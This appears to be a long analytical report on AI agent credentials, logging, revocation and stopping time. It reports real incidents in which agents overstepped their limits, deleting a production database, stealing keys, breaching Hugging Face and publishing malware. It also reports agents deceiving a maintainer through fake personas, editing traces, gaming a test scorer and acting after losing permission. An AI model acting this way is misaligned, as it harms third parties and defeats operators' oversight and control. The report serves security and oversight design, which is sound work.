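As Zhao explains, the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. But the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. Whether the example agent counts as high-risk would depend on what its servers are used for.

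### What a perfect log still can't show

An agent's log alone can't prove that the log is complete. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories with identical logs. In one, the agent did only what it recorded, and in the other it also did something forbidden and left that out of the log. Any test that reads only the log must return the same result for both, so it can never safely confirm that the agent followed the rules. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints don't help, because the missing act changes none of them.

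An investigator has to compare the agent's log with records the agent doesn't write, such as the database's list of restores. If a restore appears only in the database's list, the agent may have done it without logging it, and if it appears only in the agent's log, it may never have happened. The comparison can't reveal actions missing from both records. A claim such as "a person approved every restore" is also easier to disprove than to confirm. One restore with no recorded approval disproves it, provided the list of approvals is complete, but confirming it requires evidence about every restore in the period.

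When credentials are shared, even a complete set of records can leave it unclear who acted. In an example Zhao constructed, an agent's signed log contains three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. A person may also have used the account, so the right verdict on the fourth email is "undecidable" until another record identifies the sender. The gateway suggested earlier for the monitoring company's API key could avoid this problem by recording which agent sent each request.

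It is also hard to tell from logs why the agent acted. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning because it varies between models, raises privacy concerns, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to record it. They log the proposed action and hashes of the documents the agent had read. From these, the investigator might learn that the agent read a planted error message seconds before the restore, but not whether the message caused the restore.

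The reasons of the person who gave permission are no easier to recover. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes proof that someone's key approved an action from proof that the person intended its effects. The records can show that Dana's account approved `backup.restore` before Dana went on leave, but not whether Dana understood that the agent might use it to overwrite a week of orders.

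## What have AI agents done with credentials they could reach?

In several incidents in 2026, agents searched for credentials that nobody had given them for the job and used them to continue their assigned tasks. Unlike most of the misuse described so far, this did not require a thief, a crash or a hostile web page. The evidence comes from an accident at a small company, several security tests that unintentionally reached real systems, and some deliberate experiments.

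### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April, according to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The company's founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the volume in nine seconds.

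Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete databases. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were lost too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, rental companies had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars.

Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but admits that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. The token used here had access to the whole account, the broadest level Railway offers. Railway's service received a valid bearer credential and handled the request like any other from a deployment script.

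Revoking the token afterwards couldn't have helped, because a single request had done all the damage. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway had recovered PocketOS's data by 27 April. It used its own disaster backups or something similar, and it now delays such deletions by 48 hours.

The agent also had written instructions against destructive commands. When Crane asked why it had ignored them, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Its answer is weak evidence of the cause, because language models can give plausible but false explanations of their actions.

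### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws in software. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says in its technical report that it ran the test without the safeguards its commercial products use, to measure what the models could do.

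OpenAI had given many test agents the same login for an internal server that supplied software packages, so the login alone couldn't show which agent had made a request. On 26 June, agents used a previously unknown flaw in the server to turn this login into an administrator's token. They then created two administrator accounts, which can outlast the token used to create them.

The server failed on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They rebuilt the server without the shared login, and testing resumed on 7 July.

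| Date | What happened next |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a separate flaw in the package server |
| 9 July | Agents obtain access tokens from the rebuilt server that last a year, but fail to get administrator rights |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shares them with other agents |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems and collect more credentials there |
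| 13 July | Agents steal the package server's signing key and issue themselves an administrator token |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | Other agents regain administrator access to the package server. An alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach |

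The credentials taken from Hugging Face gave the agents access to its cloud accounts, code repositories, private network and staff messaging system. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one machine to administering parts of several clusters. One agent forged a token with Hugging Face's signing material and used the token to download a private file from a user's account.

The stolen signing keys were more useful than any single token because an agent that has one can issue its own tokens. Cancelling those tokens one by one doesn't stop the agent while services still trust the key. The revocation on 5 July had removed the credentials the agents held at the time, but eight days later agents had administrator access to the package server again.

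The agents that regained access on 19 July belonged to a different test run and used a different model from those that had stolen the key. They found the key material, and code for forging tokens, in files the earlier agents had left on the server. This matters for identity continuity because no registry or record of lineage would count them as the same agent, but they inherited the same access. They then read 956 secrets from a store in OpenAI's cloud.

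Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company then revoked and rotated the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the last recorded action in Hugging Face's systems to 13 July, after the company's security team cut network access. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and began a full rebuild of the compromised cluster.

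On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own breach. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

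OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, Claude broke into real organisations. An outside partner had built the tests, and the prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models had been through safety training but ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's products.

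In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It took application and infrastructure credentials and reached a database of production data.

Claude Mythos 5 created accounts as well as taking credentials. It registered an email address and an account on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen real systems ran the package. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials collected from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. PyPI removed the package after about an hour, which limited the number of victims but didn't cancel the credentials the agent already had. Only the organisation that issued them could do that, and neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had noticed an intrusion.

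In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application, partly by using credentials exposed on a web page. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In July, Anthropic attributed most of this to the configuration error and to Claude's belief that it was in a simulation. After a longer analysis in September, Anthropic withdrew part of that explanation and concluded that the models had tended to explain away good evidence that the systems were real, and that they had acted recklessly. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because the model usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the transcript. The September search covered about 481 million transcripts. It found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed, but nothing else as serious.

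The rate of six runs in 141,006 is a poor guide to what an agent will do when it gets stuck. Anthropic built a test that resembled the PyPI incident and could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

Anthropic admits that its checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. It has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, but says it is still difficult to reliably find a model's most worrying behaviour in advance.

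### Accounts left for later agents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 was again running without its cyber safeguards.

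In the most serious case, an agent created several fake people online and used them to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

The agent also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. As with a shared API key, the activity of several agents then appears under one account. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and says it can't be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

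### What an agent forgets after a reset

Okta, which sells identity software, ran smaller and more artificial tests on agents built with OpenClaw. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, asked one agent to fill in a form on a mock shop's website. The agent put its password, an API key and a GitHub token in the email address field. It ran on a small model designed to work without the usual restrictions, so the result may not apply to mainstream models. In another test, an agent handed over a refresh token when asked, then immediately warned that the token was exposed and should be revoked.

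In the test most relevant to long-running agents, the tester played an attacker who had taken over the user's chat account. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed that sending an OAuth token through the chat would be unsafe and displayed it on the computer's own screen instead. After the tester reset the agent, it no longer remembered that the token was on display, and the tester got it to send the token out.

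The agent had lost the knowledge that made the second request look dangerous, not a formal rule, and its access to the computer was unchanged. An agent that restarts every day, like the example agent, could lose its caution this way each day if the caution exists only in the conversation. Saving it in the agent's memory files helps only if an attacker can't edit them, and in this test the attacker could have edited those files.

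### How long attribution took

| Case | When it began | When the operator traced it to its agent | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | 24 April | The same day | The database was gone |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9 July, by Hugging Face's timeline | 20 July | Stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April at the earliest | 24 July | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
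| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Gathering transcripts for an outside investigator |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about unusual outgoing data |

The delays happened even though the companies had records. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events and had found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts. But each company had only part of the evidence, and Hugging Face said on 16 July that it still didn't know which model was behind the attack. Anthropic had stored the transcripts of its incidents for months before anyone searched them for this kind of behaviour.

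Attribution alone isn't enough either. On 27 June, nearly two weeks before the first action against Hugging Face, an alert about network scanning led OpenAI's responders to the ExploitGym agents. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

### Were the agents trying to preserve themselves?

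An agent that collects keys, creates spare accounts and regains access after a revocation looks like it is trying to survive. Researchers were already testing models for the necessary skills before these incidents. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of 86 tasks from AISI, measured whether models could obtain money and computing power, copy their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and keep running on new machines. The five models tested could do many of the individual tasks but did not pose a credible threat of self-replication. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

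The 2026 incidents show how far some of those parts have come. Mythos 5 failed to get money for a phone number it wanted for an email account, so it found a free email provider and continued. OpenAI's agents kept stolen access inside a professionally defended network for days. These incidents were accidents rather than a repeat of the RepliBench tasks, so they don't provide a new score. Anthropic also reports that Claude did not copy itself out of the test environment in any of the company's first three incidents.

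The agents fairly clearly wanted the access to get a better test score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the program that scored their test worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI puts more weight on a search for the answers. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Anthropic likewise found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents.

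METR describes some agents that joined experiments likely to make them fail their own task, because the results would help other agents. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that judged "Sacrifice rational" and mentions another that was asked to accept "permadeath". An agent firmly set on preserving itself would be unlikely to volunteer for such experiments. The AISI agent willingly swapped one false name for another, which also suggests that it treated identities as disposable tools.

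These cases don't show what an agent would do on day 89 if it knew that its credentials would be cancelled the next day. The runs were short, lasting between 10 and 34 hours in Anthropic's incidents, and nobody told the agents that they were about to be retired or replaced. The agents' motives are also unclear. Lasting access is useful for almost any difficult task, so an agent might create a spare account either to survive or to get a high score. The return of administrator access after 5 July came from new runs working on the same test, not from agents defending accounts they had lost.

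### The case for calling these ordinary access failures

Many security specialists consider the agents' motives irrelevant. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security calls the PocketOS deletion "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy". Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) breaks down the agents' progress through Hugging Face into a short series of credentials that they read without defeating any authentication check. Token Security's *AI Agents on the Loose* (2026) lists weak passwords, exposed keys and overly broad roles across the summer's incidents, and describes credentials as the agents' means rather than their goal.

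All three companies sell products for managing credentials, but the details mostly support their claims. The damage depended on what the credentials the agent found allowed it to do. At PocketOS, a token meant for web domains could also delete a database. At Hugging Face, several clusters shared one credential for connecting to them, and it had full administrator rights. Other credentials were of no use to the agents. Token Security notes that some valid cloud keys had no permission to change anything, and that a database rejected correct credentials because they came from an unapproved source.

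Token lifetime mattered too. An expiry of one hour would have protected PocketOS only because the token was old, since the agent needed just nine seconds to use it. The token had been sitting in a file, and if it had expired an hour after Crane created it, it would have been useless when the agent found it. The same goes for the 14 Hugging Face credentials in the public dataset, which are among the many old secrets that still work years after they leak.

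The argument is weaker for OpenAI's package server, which issued an administrator's token because of a flaw nobody knew about. Careful permissions wouldn't have removed the flaw, although separate logins would have made it easier to see which agents were using it. The test conditions also limit how far the July cases apply elsewhere. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it repeated the evaluation with the harness and instructions from its commercial product. That limit doesn't apply to the PocketOS case, in which the agent was a commercial product doing routine work for a paying customer.

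Agents also make a forgotten key on a company's own machine an ordinary risk. Such a key used to be dangerous mainly if an outsider broke in or an employee turned dishonest. An agent already has access to the machine and permission to read its files, and it may start searching them as soon as its own credential fails. It can also keep trying for a long time at little cost. The intrusion at Hugging Face involved about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, most of which achieved nothing.

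## Can an operator still stop an agent that replaces its own keys?

OpenAI revoked its test agents' credentials on 5 July, but eight days later agents stole a signing key and issued themselves a new token. Revocation works only while someone other than the agent decides whether it gets another credential. But an agent that runs for 90 days needs thousands of new keys, and nobody will issue them one at a time, so the operator has to decide which parts of credential rotation the agent may do alone.

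### Five powers over credentials

An agent re-keys itself when it obtains or creates new keys for its own use. That can involve any of five powers:

| Power | For the example agent | What the operator loses if the agent holds it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Renew a credential through an outside issuer | Getting the next one-hour certificate | A person's check on each renewal, though the issuer can still refuse |
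| Register a new key | Having the issuer accept a different public key under the agent's name | The ability to stop the agent by cancelling a key |
| Enrol a new host or copy | Adding a registration entry for cluster B | Control over where the agent runs and how many copies exist |
| Create identities or tokens | Opening an account for a sub-agent, or making an API key | A full list of what to cancel |
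| Change the issuing policy or root key | Editing the rules on who gets a certificate | The ability to refuse at all |

SPIRE creates a new key at every renewal, so renewing a credential and replacing its key look like one step. But SPIRE's node helper generates that key on a machine the server has checked, and the agent can't submit one from elsewhere. If the agent could register any key it liked, cancelling the current key would achieve little, and the operator would have to block the agent's identifier instead. Under KERI's pre-rotation, a harness that holds the next key has full power to register keys of its choice.

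Extra copies can multiply an agent's authority even when each copy obeys its limits. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two modified successors. A system that checks each successor separately against that limit lets them spend 200 in total. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the successors divide whatever the original had left, and the original loses its authority in the same step. Their prototype made the right decision in all 32 test cases, but it doesn't authenticate the caller, so the tests don't show whether it can handle stolen or forged identities.

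A new copy of an agent can also undo a revocation. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) includes a test case in which a successor appears after the old copy has lost its permission. The system must refuse the successor until someone gives it new authority, and must keep the old copy's outstanding commitments on record.

The fourth power causes trouble later, when the operator fails to cancel an account or token because they don't know it exists. The fifth is the most serious because an agent that can change the issuing rules can give itself the other four powers.

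A system can automate the first power and leave the fifth to humans. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) describes a design for supercomputers in which each machine renews its lease automatically by sending a signed "heartbeat", a regular signal that it is still running. Only an administrator can approve a change to how long a machine may go without renewing. Zhu and Wang likewise require an independent grant for any new root of authority, and they don't count approvals from certifiers that the agent controls, however many there are. The Continuity Kernel similarly checks each change to an agent's state against the permissions that applied before it.

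### The case for self-service

The example agent renews its certificate 48 times a day. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that machine identities outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to one. If all of them renewed that often, a company would process more than 3,840 renewals a day for every employee. A person who had to approve each renewal would add delay without really examining any of them.

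An agent can also respond quickly to a leak. If the harness finds one of its own keys in a debugging log at 03:00, it could request a replacement and cancel the old key within seconds, while the on-call administrator might not see the alert until morning. The benefit is small for a certificate that expires by 04:00 anyway, but large for an API key with no expiry date.

Automatic replacement also keeps secrets away from people. When an administrator replaces an API key by hand, the new key may pass through a clipboard, a chat message and a file before it reaches the harness, and a forgotten copy in any of them could cause a security incident.

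These are good arguments for the first power, and for the second if the issuer checks where the new key came from, but they are much weaker for the other three. The example agent moves once in 90 days, so the operator can easily approve that move in person. The main exception is an agent that starts hundreds of short-lived sub-agents, since it needs new identities faster than people can approve them. An outside issuer could create those identities automatically, within limits on their number, permissions and lifetime, and would have a list of them.

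The agent should always be free to cancel its own credentials. If it does so by mistake, the worst result is an outage.

### Why expiry is not enough

A one-hour certificate lets an operator stop an agent within the hour only if something outside the agent can refuse to renew it. If the agent controls the issuer, it can renew the certificate indefinitely, as if it held a key with no expiry date. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on letting agents use people's accounts, argues that delegation without effective revocation would begin to resemble handing over the account.

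The same dependence appears in much faster schemes. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, considers an agent that has started 50 sub-agents. The operator stops the parent, but the sub-agents have tokens valid for an hour and keep working. Under Deochake's scheme, the parent signs a heartbeat every ten seconds, and a sub-agent must include a recent one whenever it proves its identity. Services check the heartbeat with the parent's public key and their own clocks, so they don't have to contact anyone. Once the heartbeats stop, the sub-agents lose access within

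longest accepted heartbeat age + interval between heartbeats + clock error

With the recommended settings, this is about 40 seconds. In a test with 49 agents in four levels, all lost access within the calculated limit.

But someone has to be able to stop the heartbeats. Deochake concedes that a thief with the parent's heartbeat key could keep producing them, and recommends storing the key in secure hardware. That makes the key hard to copy, but a parent agent that is still running can keep using it. The topmost heartbeat should therefore come from a system the operator controls. Deochake also assumes that outside monitoring will detect the problem, which may take far longer than 40 seconds.

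### Calculating the stopping time

The time needed to end an agent's access has three parts:

stopping time = detection + decision + longest remaining life of any credential that nobody can revoke

Suppose the example agent starts deleting the wrong files at 09:00 on day 30. Monitoring raises an alert at 11:00, and at 11:30 the operator decides to stop the agent and deletes its registration entry. The services check only whether its certificate has expired. Compare an agent that has nothing but the certificate with one that also obtained a 90-day token on day 20:

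| | Certificate only | Certificate and 90-day token |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Decision | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Longest remaining life | Up to 1 hour | 80 days |
| Access ends | By 12:30 on day 30 | Day 110 |

The token outlasts the agent's planned retirement by 20 days. If its issuer could revoke it at 11:30, and services rejected it within 30 seconds, the certificate would again be the last credential to expire. But the operator must know the token exists, so in practice nobody can revoke one that is missing from the operator's records.

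"Remaining life" also has to include the lifetime of anything the agent can still get with a credential before that credential expires. In the earlier example, a one-hour certificate led to almost ten hours of access.

The calculation suggests that the operator of the agent with the long token should get rid of the token first, because faster detection saves at most two hours out of 80 days. For the agent with only a certificate, detection matters most. AISI took about three days to trace its July incident, and with a delay like that, replacing one-hour certificates with five-minute ones would shorten the total by only about 1%.

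The damage also depends on how fast the agent works. At one request per second, the first agent could send up to 3,600 requests after the operator's decision, and the second about 6.9 million. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes limiting the number of times an agent can use a credential before renewing it. In a simulation with an agent that made 100 calls per time step, a credential lasting 60 steps allowed 6,000 calls after revocation, while one limited to 50 uses allowed at most 50, however fast the agent was. This would help against an agent that sends unwanted emails or copies customer records, but not against a single request that deletes a database.

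An operator may remain legally exposed after an agent loses access. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that, at common law, cancelling an agent's authority doesn't automatically release the operator from responsibility for what the agent does next. Someone who deals with the agent in good faith, without knowing of the cancellation, may still be able to hold the operator to the deal. The operator should therefore record when each outside company learned that the agent had lost its authority.

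### Actions already under way

The formula assumes that an agent's actions end when its credentials do. But if the example agent has scheduled a deletion for 02:00 and the backup service runs the job under its own account, cancelling the agent's credentials won't stop the deletion.

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) examine what different stop signals prove. A reply confirming cancellation shows only that a service accepted the request. Even after a process has ended or a token has been revoked, an earlier message may still be waiting in a queue. In their tests, an action the agent had already scheduled still went ahead if the operator only cancelled the task or only withdrew the permission at its source. It failed when the service that would carry it out also blocked requests made under the old permission. Their protocol reports "indeterminate"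 if any service can't confirm its state, and never treats a timeout as success.

The stop controls in agent software are also less reliable than their names suggest. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested approval, cancellation and timeout controls in six widely used frameworks, and none fully worked as promised. In all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, the pause stopped one branch of the work while a parallel action went ahead, so a person could reject an action that had already happened. This occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models on unmodified frameworks, but not in more natural customer-service tasks, where the models made their changes one at a time. Khan proposes a separate gate that every action must pass through, which added about a millisecond per change.

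Permission can also lapse while an agent is still preparing to use it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an approval and prepares a software release. The owner then withdraws the approval. A service that checks only the software's version still publishes the release, because the software hasn't changed. Among 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed, 12 involved an approval that didn't cover what the product did. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after something relevant had changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

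Santos-Grueiro's solution has the service check permission at the moment it makes a change permanent. The permission must still be in force and match the exact request. The facts it relied on must still be true, any earlier steps must be complete, and the agent must still be allowed to act by that route. All these conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose approval 3 covers a support ticket at version 7. The ticket changes to version 8, and someone grants approval 4 for that version, then withdraws it. A service that checked separately that approval 3 is in force and that version 8 is current would allow the change, even though no approval in force covers version 8.

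In one experiment, agents were asked to fix software bugs and publish the result, but they lost permission to publish to the live system after reading the approval. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 still published there in all 12 runs where the service didn't check for permission. When the service did check, all 12 attempts failed. In 11 of those runs, the agent followed a suggestion in its instructions and published to a test system it had separate permission to use. In the other, it stopped.

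A refusal by a service built to refuse is no surprise. A second experiment is more informative about the agents, because it measured how often they finished a task without permission when nothing stopped them. The instructions allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. In some runs the agents received a notice of the change in authority, and in others they had a tool for checking it:

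| Model | No signal | Notice | Checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filters blocked some runs. Telling an agent that its permission had changed worked well for the three strongest models. Giving the agent a tool to find out for itself helped much less, except with GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the tool in 34 of 36 runs. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures after a notice, the notice came too late because the model had already sent the change along with the preparation step. The operator should send notices, but the service still has to check the agent's permission.

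Ordinary performance tests can miss the problem. In every run of three customer-service tasks from a public benchmark, four of the models made the requested change after losing permission. They still received full marks because the scoring program checked only the final database.

The check is harder when one service stores the approval and another makes the change. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the first service issues a single-use reservation that soon expires. Like a lease, the reservation can still work after a revocation. If each clock is accurate to within a second, a ten-second reservation could still work 12 seconds after it was issued, so the stopping time should include that delay too.

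### Safeguards and their weak points

The most important safeguard is an issuer that the agent can't administer, because the other safeguards depend on someone being able to refuse the agent new credentials. This safeguard fails if the agent has administrator rights over the issuer's machines, its backups or the system that configures it. The example agent manages whole clusters, so the issuer should run outside those clusters, under separate accounts. The separation can be lost if someone widens the agent's permissions for an urgent repair and forgets to narrow them. The operator should therefore recheck the separation whenever the agent's permissions change.

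The issuer can also limit the task's total duration. It would issue no certificate that runs past day 90 unless a person extends the task. This stops agents that everyone has forgotten, but it is little use in an emergency, because on day 30 the limit is still 60 days away. It also doesn't affect tokens from other issuers, and extensions can become routine.

Enrolling hosts, creating identities and changing the issuing policy should each need approval from two people. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Five Eyes intelligence partners, similarly recommends that a person approve high-impact actions and that system designers, not the agent, decide which actions need approval, according to CyberScoop. Two approvals provide little extra protection if both people rely on the same description written by the agent. The issuer should show them the actual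 change, such as the new registration entry. The two approving accounts must not be under the control of one person or of the agent.

People should also hold the recovery keys, preferably offline and divided so that no one person can use them alone. The operator can then replace the issuer's keys even if the agent has taken control of the issuer. Recovery fails if the key holders have left the company, can't be reached outside working hours or have never practised the procedure. Services also have to accept the replacement keys, which could take much longer than reaching the key holders.

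Keeping keys from the model, as the IETF draft requires, doesn't stop harmful requests if the harness signs every request the model generates. In a message to the WIMSE mailing list, Bu (2026) argues for a separate component that uses the credentials under its own, narrower policy, which still applies if a planted instruction misdirects the model.

Restricting where a credential works, such as having a service accept it only from cluster B, makes a stolen copy less useful. The restriction doesn't stop harmful requests from the agent itself, which already runs in cluster B. It also tends to loosen over time, as when an operator moving the agent from cluster A adds cluster B to the allowed locations and never removes cluster A.

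With a complete inventory, the operator can calculate the stopping time, but Kurtz and Krawiecka say that most organisations don't know what their AI systems can access. A missing entry is hard to notice. The operator should compile the list from issuers' and services' records, since an agent's list may leave out credentials it created before a crash or reset. If the agent has ever been able to create its own identities, the operator can't be sure the list is complete.

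The best way to find gaps in revocation is to rehearse it. The operator stops the agent at a quiet time, measures how long each step takes, and looks for anything that still works. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) also asks organisations to have ways to interrupt or halt agents. A rehearsal on an idle agent won't reveal queued jobs, so the agent should have some harmless work in progress. A rehearsal also tests only the credentials and services in use that day, so the operator should repeat it after the move to cluster B.

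If an operator had time for only two of these, the outside issuer and the inventory would probably be the best choice.

### The costs of keeping control

The first drawback is outages, because frequent renewals make agents more dependent on the issuer. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests tokens that last about five minutes, so that a revoked agent soon fails to get another, but acknowledges that the refreshes add delay. With Deochake's heartbeats, a service can't distinguish a parent the operator has stopped from one with a broken network connection. Spare heartbeats, extra delivery routes and a grace period reduced wrongful refusals to 0.01% under extreme packet loss, but a grace period also gives a revoked agent more time to act.

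Checks at the moment of action can also block legitimate work. When 16 workers in Santos-Grueiro's tests tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because its change made the other workers' approvals out of date. The tests didn't cover what happens when the approval service fails.

An issuer outage is especially a problem for a maintenance agent, which may be the program that normally repairs the issuer. People need a way to log in without the issuer so they can fix it.

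Approval fatigue is also a problem. The example agent might ask to use one of the last three powers ten times in 90 days, which two people can manage, but an agent that started 200 sub-agents a day would produce 18,000 requests. The approvers would do better to approve a rule once, with a limit on how many sub-agents may exist and what they may do. Khan also points to research on automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine proposes. A reliable gate ensures that a rejection takes effect, but it can't improve the approvers' judgement.

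The last drawback is that this lets the operator misuse the agent's identity. Anyone who controls the issuer can issue a certificate in the agent's name, act as the agent, and leave records that attribute those actions to it. People who hold the recovery keys can transfer its identity to another program. The agent's users are also at risk. An administrator who impersonated the example agent could use Dana's permission to restore backups, and the database would record that the agent had acted for Dana.

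The operator can reduce this risk by separating the power to stop an agent from the power to issue its credentials. Anyone on call should be able to block renewals and cancel credentials alone, since the worst that person could do is cause an outage. Issuing a credential by hand, or using a recovery key, should take two people and leave an entry in a log that neither can edit.
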